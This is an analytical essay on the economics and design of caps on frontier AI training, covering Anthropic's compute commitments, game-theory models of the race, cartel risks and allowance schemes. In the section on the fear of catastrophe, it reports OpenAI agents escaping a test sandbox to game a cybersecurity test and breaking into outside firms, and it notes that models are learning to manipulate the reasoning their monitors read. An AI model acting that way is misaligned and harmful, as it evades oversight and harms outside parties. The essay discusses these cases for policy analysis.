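OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to sell shares to the public, and it has published no comparable list of contracts. Its best-known figure is the $500 billion for Stargate, a data-centre plan whose costs it expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX, according to CNA. Because that figure is planned spending by four backers, it can't be compared with one company's minimum payments. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has to get most of its computing power from other companies, so the same argument probably applies to it, but nobody can yet calculate how strongly.

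Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending on buildings and equipment for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled in the spring and Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans in July. Separately, the ratings agency Moody's counted $2.8 trillion in leases, purchase commitments and other contracts that the five largest cloud companies had signed but that were not yet on their balance sheets, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Those payments run over many years.

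Adding these numbers together would count some data centres twice. If Google builds data centres because Anthropic has promised it $121.3 billion, the same machines appear in both Anthropic's commitments and Google's capital spending.

As developers, Alphabet and Meta are also less exposed than Anthropic, which gets substantially all its revenue from AI. They can pay for idle chips out of advertising profits or use them to run their other products.

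### Moving compute from research to customers

Under a cap on training, a developer could still use its computers to serve customers. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what that might earn.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.29 billion of revenue and $8.95 billion of compute costs, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free use of Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The $5.93 billion is an estimate because Anthropic doesn't disclose the split. It also covers many experiments and internal agents, so the largest training runs may have taken only a small part of it.

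Suppose a cap stops Anthropic from using a quarter of its $5.93 billion of research compute. The company treats its compute as one shared pool, so it could use that $1.48 billion worth to serve customers instead. Each dollar of compute for customers brought in $6.84 of revenue ($16.29 billion ÷ $2.38 billion). If enough customers are waiting and prices hold, the freed compute would bring in another $10.1 billion, raising revenue by 62%. Marketing and the commissions that Anthropic pays to cloud companies took about 19% of revenue, and the company has already paid for the compute. On these optimistic assumptions, the cap would improve its operating result by roughly $8 billion, turning the $693 million loss it actually made in those six months into a large profit.

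But a cap that covers the industry would free compute at every developer, and they would all try to sell it at once. How far prices fall depends on the elasticity of demand, η. An elasticity of 2 means that a price cut of 1% leads customers to buy about 2% more. If k is the factor by which capacity for customers grows, and the developers sell all of it, then:

new price = old price × k^(−1/η)

new revenue = old revenue × k^(1 − 1/η)

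In the example k is (2.38 + 1.48) ÷ 2.38, or 1.62. If every developer's capacity for customers grows by that factor and market shares stay the same, Anthropic's half-year looks like this:

| Case | Change in price | Revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet demand, stable prices | 0% | $26.4 billion | +$10.1 billion |
| All developers sell, η = 2 | −22% | $20.8 billion | +$4.5 billion |
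| All developers sell, η = 1 | −38% | $16.3 billion | 0 |
| All developers sell, η = 0.5 | −62% | $10.0 billion | −$6.3 billion |

With an elasticity below 1, the developers would earn more as a group by leaving some machines idle. Each would still want to sell, since the machines are already paid for and a lower price takes customers from the others. Take-or-pay contracts make a price war more likely because a company can't save money by using fewer machines.

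The recent past suggests that demand is quite elastic. AI text processing has become 97% cheaper since the end of 2024, falling from $17 to 50 cents, according to the investment researcher Morningstar in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold in a single year of that period. A Morningstar analyst thought that even another 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing as fast as it has. But models also became far better in those years, and much of the new demand came from people who could now use AI for programming. A cap would slow that improvement, so customers would probably respond less to lower prices under a cap than they did without one.

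Anthropic might not have to sell the freed compute. Rijo reported that in the third quarter Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, and made an operating loss of $567 million. One-fourth of its research compute, at the first-half rate, is worth about $740 million every three months. If Anthropic had used that in place of short-term rentals, it would have made a small operating profit without winning any new customers.

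Anthropic could also leave its largest flexible contract, under which it pays SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year. From early 2027, it can give 90 days' notice to end the contract, and SpaceXAI would take the loss. The option to leave weakens the claim that Anthropic is trapped by its commitments.

### Unmet demand and the age of models

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Companies selling shares have an incentive to make such claims. But Anthropic is also renting more chips at a premium, which it would hardly do if it had spare ones, so idle chips are not the immediate danger.

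But demand could change well before the contracts end, so a shortage of compute in 2026 is little evidence of demand in 2029. Anthropic's revenue grew by 88% in February but only 4% in September, according to calculations by the former stock analyst Henry Blodget reported in The Irish Times. Customers who pay by usage supplied 83% of its revenue in the first half of the year, and five customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months. Some large customers have been pushing their staff towards in-house models, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

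Anthropic's reliance on new models is a more serious reason to doubt that it would profit from a cap. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Azhar (2026) concluded in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that new models seem key to growth. If a cap slowed Anthropic's major releases from every few months to every 12, its newest major model would be more than six months old for half of each year.

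It is easy to read too much into that statistic. Customers switch to the newest Claude partly because it is available, and if no newer one appeared, most would presumably keep paying for the current one. An old model loses sales mainly when a competitor offers a better one, or an equally good one for less. There is some evidence for this in the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed sharply. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

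A cap that slowed every developer equally would therefore hurt Anthropic much less than one might expect from the 80% figure, though Anthropic would still miss out on customers whom only a better model could win. A cap would hurt it more if challengers were left free to catch up. Epoch, like Erickson, puts open models only about four months behind the frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half the text in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers seem willing to pay a great deal for a modest lead in quality. If the frontier stood still for a year and the challengers closed the gap, Anthropic could probably keep its chips in use, but at much lower prices.

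The timing would be bad for Anthropic too. In the first months of a cap, it would have new models, customers waiting and spare compute to serve them. Slower releases would hurt it more and more after that, just as its annual payments rose from about $70 billion to well over $100 billion. A chief executive planning four years ahead would therefore fight a cap, even though it might look attractive over the first year.

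### Shareholders and lenders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and its market value reached around $2 trillion that day. Investors pay such a price only if they expect rapid growth, but the company's directors are not legally obliged to resist everything that would slow it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Even at ordinary corporations such as Alphabet and Microsoft, courts rarely overrule directors on business strategy.

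Shareholders can't easily vote the managers out either. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust meant to protect the company's mission elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models and said Anthropic wouldn't give in to business pressure, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

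Investors have more influence through Anthropic's need for new money than through shareholder votes, which the founders could safely ignore. Anthropic has warned that it may need more financing sooner than it anticipated, and a lower share price would make that financing more expensive. Many employees also hold shares. The founders would therefore find it much harder to ignore a long fall in the price while trying to raise another hundred billion dollars.

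A cap that reduced Anthropic's sales could also raise its borrowing costs and dilute its shareholders, because some of its financing terms depend on revenue. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), a summary of reporting by Fortune, describes an arrangement under which Anthropic may give Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes (loans that the holder can turn into shares) to cover its lease payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13%, which would add $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. Broadcom may also then be able to convert the notes at a 15% discount to the market price.

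Other suppliers make their funding depend on physical progress. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to a milestone in computing capacity, and Google and AMD tie some of their funding to leases or to equipment going into service. If the law delayed the data centres, this money would arrive late or not at all. A limit on the size of a training run wouldn't affect those milestones.

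Suppliers have also put their own credit at risk. In October, four financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must cover the shortfall, which could cost it about $43 billion. Fewer companies can use these specialised chips than Nvidia's, so they would be harder to rent to somebody else. Broadcom therefore has good reason to oppose a law that might push its customer into default, and Anthropic depends on Broadcom for its next data centres.

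### Which caps the commitments give reason to oppose

A limit on the largest training run would do the least damage to a company with contracts like these. Anthropic could still use every chip it has paid for to serve customers, run experiments or train smaller models. A growth factor of 2 might not disrupt its plans much. It expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Setting aside improvements in the chips, if its largest run also doubled, that run would take up about the same share of its machines. Anthropic might still object that the limit would slow its models' progress or that rivals would escape it, but it couldn't argue that its contracts made the limit unaffordable.

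Rules on how a company divides its compute would cost more. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 70% of a company's compute must go to outside customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers, including free users, got at most 34%. To comply, Anthropic would have had to move another $3.2 billion worth of compute to them, roughly doubling what it served. If its rivals did the same, the outcomes in the pessimistic rows of the table would become much more likely. Anthropic could still use all the compute it had bought, but it would depend on the market absorbing a sudden glut.

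A cap on chips or data centres would be far worse. If the government limited how many chips a company could operate, Anthropic would owe rent on chips it could not use to train models or serve customers, and it would lose the extra revenue in the worked example. If the government limited construction instead, Anthropic might avoid part of the bill for data centres that never opened, because it would mostly pay on delivery. How much it avoided would depend on how each contract treats a change in the law. It would still lose the sales it had planned to make with that capacity and the loans tied to its completion.

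Anthropic's conduct fits this ranking. It had $54.6 billion in non-cancellable commitments at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and it signed most of its other commitments in the year Amodei began calling for a slower frontier. Signing those contracts would have been reckless for a company that expected or wanted a limit on data centres, but it could make sense for one that favoured a limit on training, as long as the limit also held back its rivals.

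## The case that leaders want a shared limit because none can slow alone

A company can refuse to slow down alone and still want a law that slows everyone. On this account, each leading developer would like the race to end, but one that slowed down alone would lose customers, staff and investors to the others, who would keep racing.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, but if they all race, they end up worse off than if they had all held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in the summer of 2026.

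A developer might want to stop racing because it costs too much or because it could lead to catastrophe. Critics of the leading developers mostly talk about the money, while defenders mostly talk about the catastrophe. Either reason would lead a company to ask for a limit on everyone, so we can't tell from the request alone which one matters to the company.

### The arithmetic of a spending race

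Economists often describe spending races with a model named after Gordon Tullock. In a Tullock contest, several firms spend money to win one prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The losers don't get their money back. If the prize is worth V, firm i spends x, and all the firms together spend S, then:

expected profit of firm i = V × x/S − x

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by (S − x)/S², so it keeps spending until V × (S − x)/S² falls to 1. If there are N equal firms, S is N × x, and each firm spends:

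x = V × (N − 1)/N²

Suppose four equal developers each spend $187.5 billion competing for $1 trillion in future profits, which only one will win. Each has a one-in-four chance, worth $250 billion, so its expected profit is $62.5 billion. If a cap halves each developer's spending to $93.75 billion, its chance of winning stays the same and its expected profit rises to $156.25 billion.

No developer can get this result by cutting its own budget:

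| One developer's expected profit | The other three spend $187.5 billion each | The other three spend $93.75 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| It spends $187.5 billion | $62.5 billion | $212.5 billion |
| It spends $93.75 billion | $49.1 billion | $156.25 billion |

In both columns, a developer earns more by spending more. If it alone halves its budget, its chance of winning falls to about 14%. If all four developers promise to halve their budgets and one breaks the promise, that developer's chance rises to 40%. So even companies that don't fear AI could want a limit that somebody else enforces, much as American cigarette makers gained from a ban on broadcast advertising.

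The gain depends on how many developers are in the race. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. With two equal firms, the same cap would raise each firm's expected profit from $250 billion to $375 billion, a much smaller proportional gain.

The model also assumes that none of the money has been spent and that the prize is fixed. Much of the leaders' money is already committed, so for several years a cap would mainly save them from signing further contracts. The prize might also shrink, because customers pay for better models and a slower frontier would produce fewer of them. In the four-firm example, the prize could fall to $625 billion before the developers were worse off under the cap, which leaves a wide margin. But a company that has to pay its suppliers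 next year can't wait for savings that arrive in 2030. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who missed the chance to sign the employees' letter, attributes the hurry partly to the two leading companies' need to pay off their debts.

### The fear of catastrophe

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, escaped a locked test environment and broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could take over the whole internet with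 a network of hijacked computers.

He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers that mattered. By 2026 he considered them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thought an extra year or two of safety research, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Coordination would provide that time, he wrote, "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". A company that slowed down alone would lose its advantage without gaining the time, since its rivals could build the dangerous system anyway.

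In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described the same bind at his own company. He wrote that OpenAI checks a model mainly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but that this is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concluded that no developer had solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Yet OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He stressed that this didn't make a great acceleration the right choice for researchers collectively.

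Pachocki also said that people will need powerful and trustworthy AI to defend themselves against other AI, especially in cybersecurity. This is the best argument against his own position, because a slowdown could lead to deaths or financial losses if attackers' tools kept improving while defenders waited. He still didn't think this argument justified racing "at all costs".

Altman had been a leading advocate of faster development. After the July attack, he told reporters that pacing AI as models improve was "in everyone's interest". He said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training because of the attack.

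More than 1,200 employees had by then signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. It asks for the means to slow down in case they become necessary, but doesn't name a date or a limit on compute. The text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also describes the competitive pressure on every company and country.

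The signatories' comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*, show that many of them share this account of the race. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was pushing all developers to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, although most industry leaders believed things could go terribly wrong.

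These employees had less to gain from public statements than their chief executives did. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by the evening of 28 July, 267 did so anonymously, which would hardly help their careers or a share sale. But the letter wasn't independent of the companies, since Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic's 533 signatories made up 47% of the total but only about a tenth of the company's staff, so the letter doesn't show what most of its employees think.

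The comments also include views that might well lead people to reject a 2x growth cap. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, opposed "arbitrary thresholds" that miss the real risk and stifle innovation. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be planned before a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace was dangerous yet.

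### How fear changes the dilemma

A company that fears catastrophe enough may want to slow down whenever its rivals do, even if nobody forces it to. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, illustrated this with two countries. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligent AI and gets there first, 60% if the other country gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes.

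Whether your country should rush depends on how much it would dislike living under the other's leadership. Suppose it values a world that it leads at 100, a world the rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to get there first. The expected values for your country are:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 63 | 16 |
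| You rush | 50 | 33 |

Now each country's best choice is to copy its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Both countries going slowly is stable, because neither gains by breaking away. Both rushing is stable for the same reason. If one country expects the other to rush, it may rush too and give the other a reason to do the same.

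The prisoner's dilemma returns if your country sees no value in a world led by the rival. A shared world is then worth 50, halfway between a world your country leads and one the rival leads. Going slowly together is worth 45, while rushing alone is still worth 50. With these probabilities, rushing alone is worth more than going slowly together whenever your country values the rival's world below about 11.

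Whether an AI company needs a limit imposed on everyone may depend on its motive. Shareholders who care only about profit get almost nothing if a competitor wins, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need an enforced limit. A founder who mainly fears extinction might keep a promise to slow down as long as she could see that the others were keeping theirs. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote under the employees' letter that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies see that everyone else also wants to slow down. He is right if most of them fear catastrophe as he does.

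One rich developer that doesn't believe in the danger could undermine a shared limit. Carlsmith notes that such a developer would rush ahead whatever the others did and wouldn't want an agreement. Competition between countries may also undermine a limit. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordination among American companies could be straightforward and saw competition with China as the much larger threat. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, because a national government can enforce rules on companies, but no comparable authority exists above nations.

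### When the leader would rather race

The equal firms in the Tullock example all gain from a cap, but a company that expects to win may not. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion to the stronger of two developers, which already has more customers, and $400 billion to the weaker. Without a cap, the stronger firm spends $204 billion and has a 71% chance of winning, for an expected profit of $510 billion. If a cap limits each firm to $100 billion, both spend that much and have an even chance of winning. The stronger firm's expected profit falls to $400 billion, while the weaker firm's rises from $33 billion to $100 billion.

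Dave Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was "beating OpenAI at its own game". If he is right about who was winning, Anthropic has little financial reason to ask for a common ceiling. It would have a good financial reason to ask for a cap that halved each company's spending, which would leave the stronger firm's odds at 71% and raise its expected profit to $612 billion. Amodei says he would prefer to limit the best models and leave challengers alone. That would cost a frontrunner money, which counts in favour of his sincerity, although he hasn't specified a form of limit that would bind Anthropic to this preference.

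Caps can also raise total spending. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed this in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), a study of lobbyists who bid for a politician's favour. In their model the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays, whereas in a Tullock contest a lower bidder still has a chance. A predictable bid would be easy to beat by a dollar, so without a cap the bidders vary their bids at random. With the same two developers as before, a ceiling of $190 billion has opposite effects in the two models:

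| Contest | Ceiling per firm | Stronger firm's spending | Weaker firm's spending | Total | Stronger firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock | None | $204 billion | $82 billion | $286 billion | $510 billion |
| Tullock | $190 billion | $190 billion | $86 billion | $276 billion | $499 billion |
| Highest spender wins | None | $200 billion on average | $80 billion on average | $280 billion | $600 billion |
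| Highest spender wins | $190 billion | $190 billion | $190 billion | $380 billion | $310 billion |

When the highest spender always wins and there is no ceiling, the weaker developer spends nothing 60% of the time, because the stronger one can outspend it at any level that makes sense for both. A $190 billion ceiling prevents the stronger developer from outspending it, so both spend the full $190 billion and each wins half the time. For the weaker developer, an even chance at $400 billion is worth $200 billion, slightly more than it spends. In this example, any ceiling between $140 billion and $200 billion raises total spending, and a ceiling below $140 billion reduces it.

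For this to happen in AI, a small lead in compute would have to nearly always decide who wins, and some challenger must have been able to afford to match the leader but held back because it expected to lose. Meta might be such a challenger, given its profits. The ceiling would also have to be the same for both firms, since a limit based on each firm's own past runs would keep the weaker one behind. But several developers already sell frontier models, and better methods can make up for less compute, so the real market is probably closer to the Tullock contest, where a ceiling on these two firms never raises total spending.

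Even if total spending rose, AI might advance more slowly. Two training runs at the cap may together cost more than one larger run but produce less capable models. Anyone judging the cap would then have to weigh the danger of having more companies at the frontier against the benefit of holding each one to less compute.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing alone

A company must tell investors in its prospectus what could hurt its business, and it can be sued for omitting something important. In its draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". If so, Anthropic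 could not slow its releases much on its own without losing its place at the frontier.

Anthropic warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving risks that its own precautions couldn't fully prevent, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Mowshowitz, who read the public filing closely, took it to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. By his reading, Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the process that Amodei wants to slow. Mowshowitz complains that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

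According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also admitted that its models might develop too quickly for it to add adequate safeguards. It said a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business. This gives its shareholders a financial reason to want rivals to be careful. A company worth about $2 trillion could lose far more from a competitor's accident than it would save on training, so it could support a limit both to prevent accidents and to protect its profits.

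Lawyers write risk sections to cover almost anything that might go wrong, so these passages are better evidence of what Anthropic thinks it can safely promise than of what it will do. Anthropic later postponed a large training run without waiting for its rivals, so the claim that no company can slow alone is too strong if it rules out any delay at all. Carlsmith calls such a delay "burning a lead", and a company can keep it up only until its lead runs out. The pressure to match rivals would be much greater over the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

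### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

The case for a shared limit resembles the case for a cartel. In the four-firm example, the developers would more than double their expected profits by agreeing to compete less, whether or not any of them worried about extinction. The economic model also treats their spending as pure waste, but that spending produces better AI systems and new data centres, so part of the companies' savings would come at customers' expense.

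Prices and output would help distinguish a shared limit on training from a cartel. A cartel makes money by selling less at a higher price. A limit on training should increase output and lower prices, since the freed compute can serve more customers. If prices for models of a given quality rose after an agreement, or if developers left machines idle while customers waited, antitrust authorities would have good reason to suspect collusion. An agreement that also set prices or divided up customers would be a cartel, whatever its members believed about AI.

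Better models are a large part of what these companies sell, so delaying their release can hurt customers even while prices fall. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If research continued at full speed, an agreement to withhold products would deprive customers of better models and stop some misuse, but it would do little about loss of control. It wouldn't have prevented the July attack, which came from agents that OpenAI was testing.

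The developers' budgets under a cap would also help show whether they wanted it for safety or for profit. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Amodei wants time for safety research to catch up, so that share ought to rise considerably if he gets that time. A company that kept the share at 6% and paid the savings to shareholders would look much more like a member of a cartel.

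A cartel's inspectors need to check only whether members are keeping to their quotas, while Amodei's outside evaluators would also report incidents and assess whether the models are safe. The evaluators would be more convincing if someone other than the developers chose and paid them. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself at all, and in June OpenAI had said that decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

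A safety agreement should also state what would end it, as Pachocki's November proposal does with its monitoring milestone. A cap that specifies only a yearly growth factor has no such condition, and firms that saved money under it would have good reason to keep it. If the developers judged the milestone themselves, they could delay it to keep the savings, or declare it met as soon as one of them was ready to race again. An outside body would have to decide, using evidence it could check for itself.

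## Who gains and who loses under different forms of cap

One design for a cap on compute growth would freeze the leaders' advantage, as critics of caps predict, but another with the same yearly growth factor would let rivals catch up within a few years. Suppose the largest training run so far is 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a leader, 10^26 for a challenger and 10^25 for an entrant, and the law lets training runs double in size every year.

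### How long catching up takes

Under a developer-specific cap, each company may double its own largest run, so the leader's largest run stays 5 times as large as the challenger's and 50 times as large as the entrant's while the law lasts.

A common ceiling would start at the leader's 5 × 10^26 and double each year, and any company could train up to it. The smaller developers could then grow as fast as their money allowed. Suppose they grow 5x a year, which is how fast frontier training compute has grown since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Each year they gain on the ceiling by a factor of 5/2, or 2.5, so the time t they need, in years, is:

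challenger: 2.5^t = 5, so t ≈ 1.8

entrant: 2.5^t = 50, so t ≈ 4.3

With no cap, if all three grow 5x a year, neither ever catches up. The largest runs after three years would be:

| | Leader | Challenger | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Developer-specific cap | 4 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Common ceiling | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

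The common ceiling doesn't change the size of the entrant's run, but it reduces the leader's from 50 times the size of the entrant's to about 3 times.

A developer-specific cap leaves developers' compute in the same ratios as if they all grew equally fast. It most harms a challenger rich enough to grow faster than the leader. Without a cap, a challenger growing 8x a year would catch up with a leader growing 5x a year in 3.4 years, but under this cap it would never catch up.

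The catch-up times depend heavily on the assumed growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. A small company can grow faster than that for a while because it needs only a small share of the chips. But if the smaller developers grew only 2.5x a year, the challenger would need 7.2 years to catch up and the entrant 17.5. They would need just as long if they grew 5x a year under a looser cap that rose 4x a year. A challenger that wants to catch up should therefore prefer a strict common cap to a loose one.

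The starting level matters too. If the ceiling started at the challenger's 10^26, the entrant would reach it in 2.5 years, and the leader could not legally repeat its own largest run for 2.3 years. But unless the law also withdrew existing models, the leader could keep selling its existing model, and nobody else could train one with as much compute in the meantime. Readers of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which would put its ceiling far below existing models, argued about this advantage. One pointed out that nuclear non-proliferation had worked although the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons. Another replied that those powers could threaten everyone else, whereas GPT-4 gave OpenAI no way to enforce a monopoly.

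### What a run at the ceiling would cost

A cap that lets companies behind the frontier catch up does little for those that can't afford to. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has improved by an average factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. At that rate, if the cap doubled each year, the cost of a training run at the cap would rise by 34% a year, or by 20% to 47% across that interval. Without a cap, the cost of a run whose compute grows 5x a year would more than triple annually.

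Suppose the leader's run costs $1 billion today and everyone pays the same price per operation. Then the challenger's largest run cost $200 million and the entrant's cost $20 million.

| | Cost of a run at the common ceiling | Cost of the leader's run without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After 1.8 years, when the challenger reaches the ceiling | $1.7 billion | $8.4 billion |
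| After 4.3 years, when the entrant reaches the ceiling | $3.5 billion | $176 billion |

Nobody is likely to pay $176 billion for one training run, so uncapped growth would probably slow before a run cost that much. But the table still supports Amodei's point that an unregulated race excludes nearly everyone. A common ceiling makes the frontier much cheaper to reach, though the entrant would still have to spend about 176 times as much on a run as it does now.

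The rate of improvement also varied widely around the average. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. At the slow rate, a ceiling run would cost 89% more each year, while at the fast rate its cost would not rise. Also, h covers only the purchase price of the chips, and a developer has to pay for servers, electricity and researchers as well.

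The cost of a training run at the cap could fall if the cap rose more slowly than hardware improved. The 58% annual growth in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* is just above h, Epoch's rate of hardware improvement, so the cost of a run at that ceiling would rise by about 6% a year. One reader of the essay wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than hardware improves. Otherwise, he thought, there would be so much unused computing power that someone could easily rush ahead of everyone else.

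### Who receives the value of allowances

A law could also cap the total amount of frontier training and issue allowances for it. The three companies' largest runs add up to 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cap for the next year were twice that, the government would give away or sell 122 allowances of 10^25 FLOP each. At $10 million each, they would be worth $1.22 billion in total.

Under grandfathering, the leader gets 100 allowances free, worth $1 billion, while the challenger gets 20 and the entrant gets 2. Without trading, this has the same effect as the developer-specific cap. With trading, an entrant that wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP can buy the eight allowances it lacks for $80 million. The old ratios no longer limit it, but it may have to pay the leader to catch up. In an auction, all three would pay for their allowances, and the public would receive the $1.22 billion.

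The leader might also refuse to sell. Keeping a competitor away from the frontier could easily be worth more to it than $80 million. For the same reason, it might buy allowances it didn't need in an auction. ACUS, a US federal body that studies how agencies work, says permit exchanges require careful oversight. A limit on how many allowances one company may hold would be an obvious safeguard.

Trading allowances creates a safety problem as well. One company could buy all 122 and use them for a single run of 1.22 × 10^27 FLOP, 2.4 times the old record. If the aim is to limit the most capable model, the law also needs a ceiling on the compute used in each run.

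In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs, adjusted for risk so that a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If independent evaluators gave a closed model a multiplier of 0.8 and an open-weight model 1.2, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need 80 permits for the closed model and 120 for the open-weight one. The higher requirement could be reasonable given the extra risk of a model that can't be recalled, but it would still seriously handicap open-weight developers. Christoph suggests spending auction revenue on audits and safety evaluation in countries that lack them.

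Larsen and colleagues' AI 2040 scenario caps the production of computing hardware and robots, sells freely tradable permits to the highest bidders, and suggests paying the revenue to citizens as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that everyone would share in the proceeds, but a few owners would still hold the machines. An auction determines who gets the permits' value but doesn't by itself spread control over AI.

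### Advantages that survive a common ceiling

A cap on the size of the largest training run wouldn't limit experiments, so the leader would still have more compute for them. Most of the compute that AI developers buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with that much more compute can test more ideas and find out which ones still work at large scale.

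Suppose those experiments give the leader a training method three times as efficient as the challenger's. To match the leader's model, the challenger would need a run three times the ceiling, which would be illegal. Without a cap, it could try to make up for its worse method by buying more chips. So a common ceiling removes the leader's advantage in the size of its runs but makes its advantage in methods harder to overcome.

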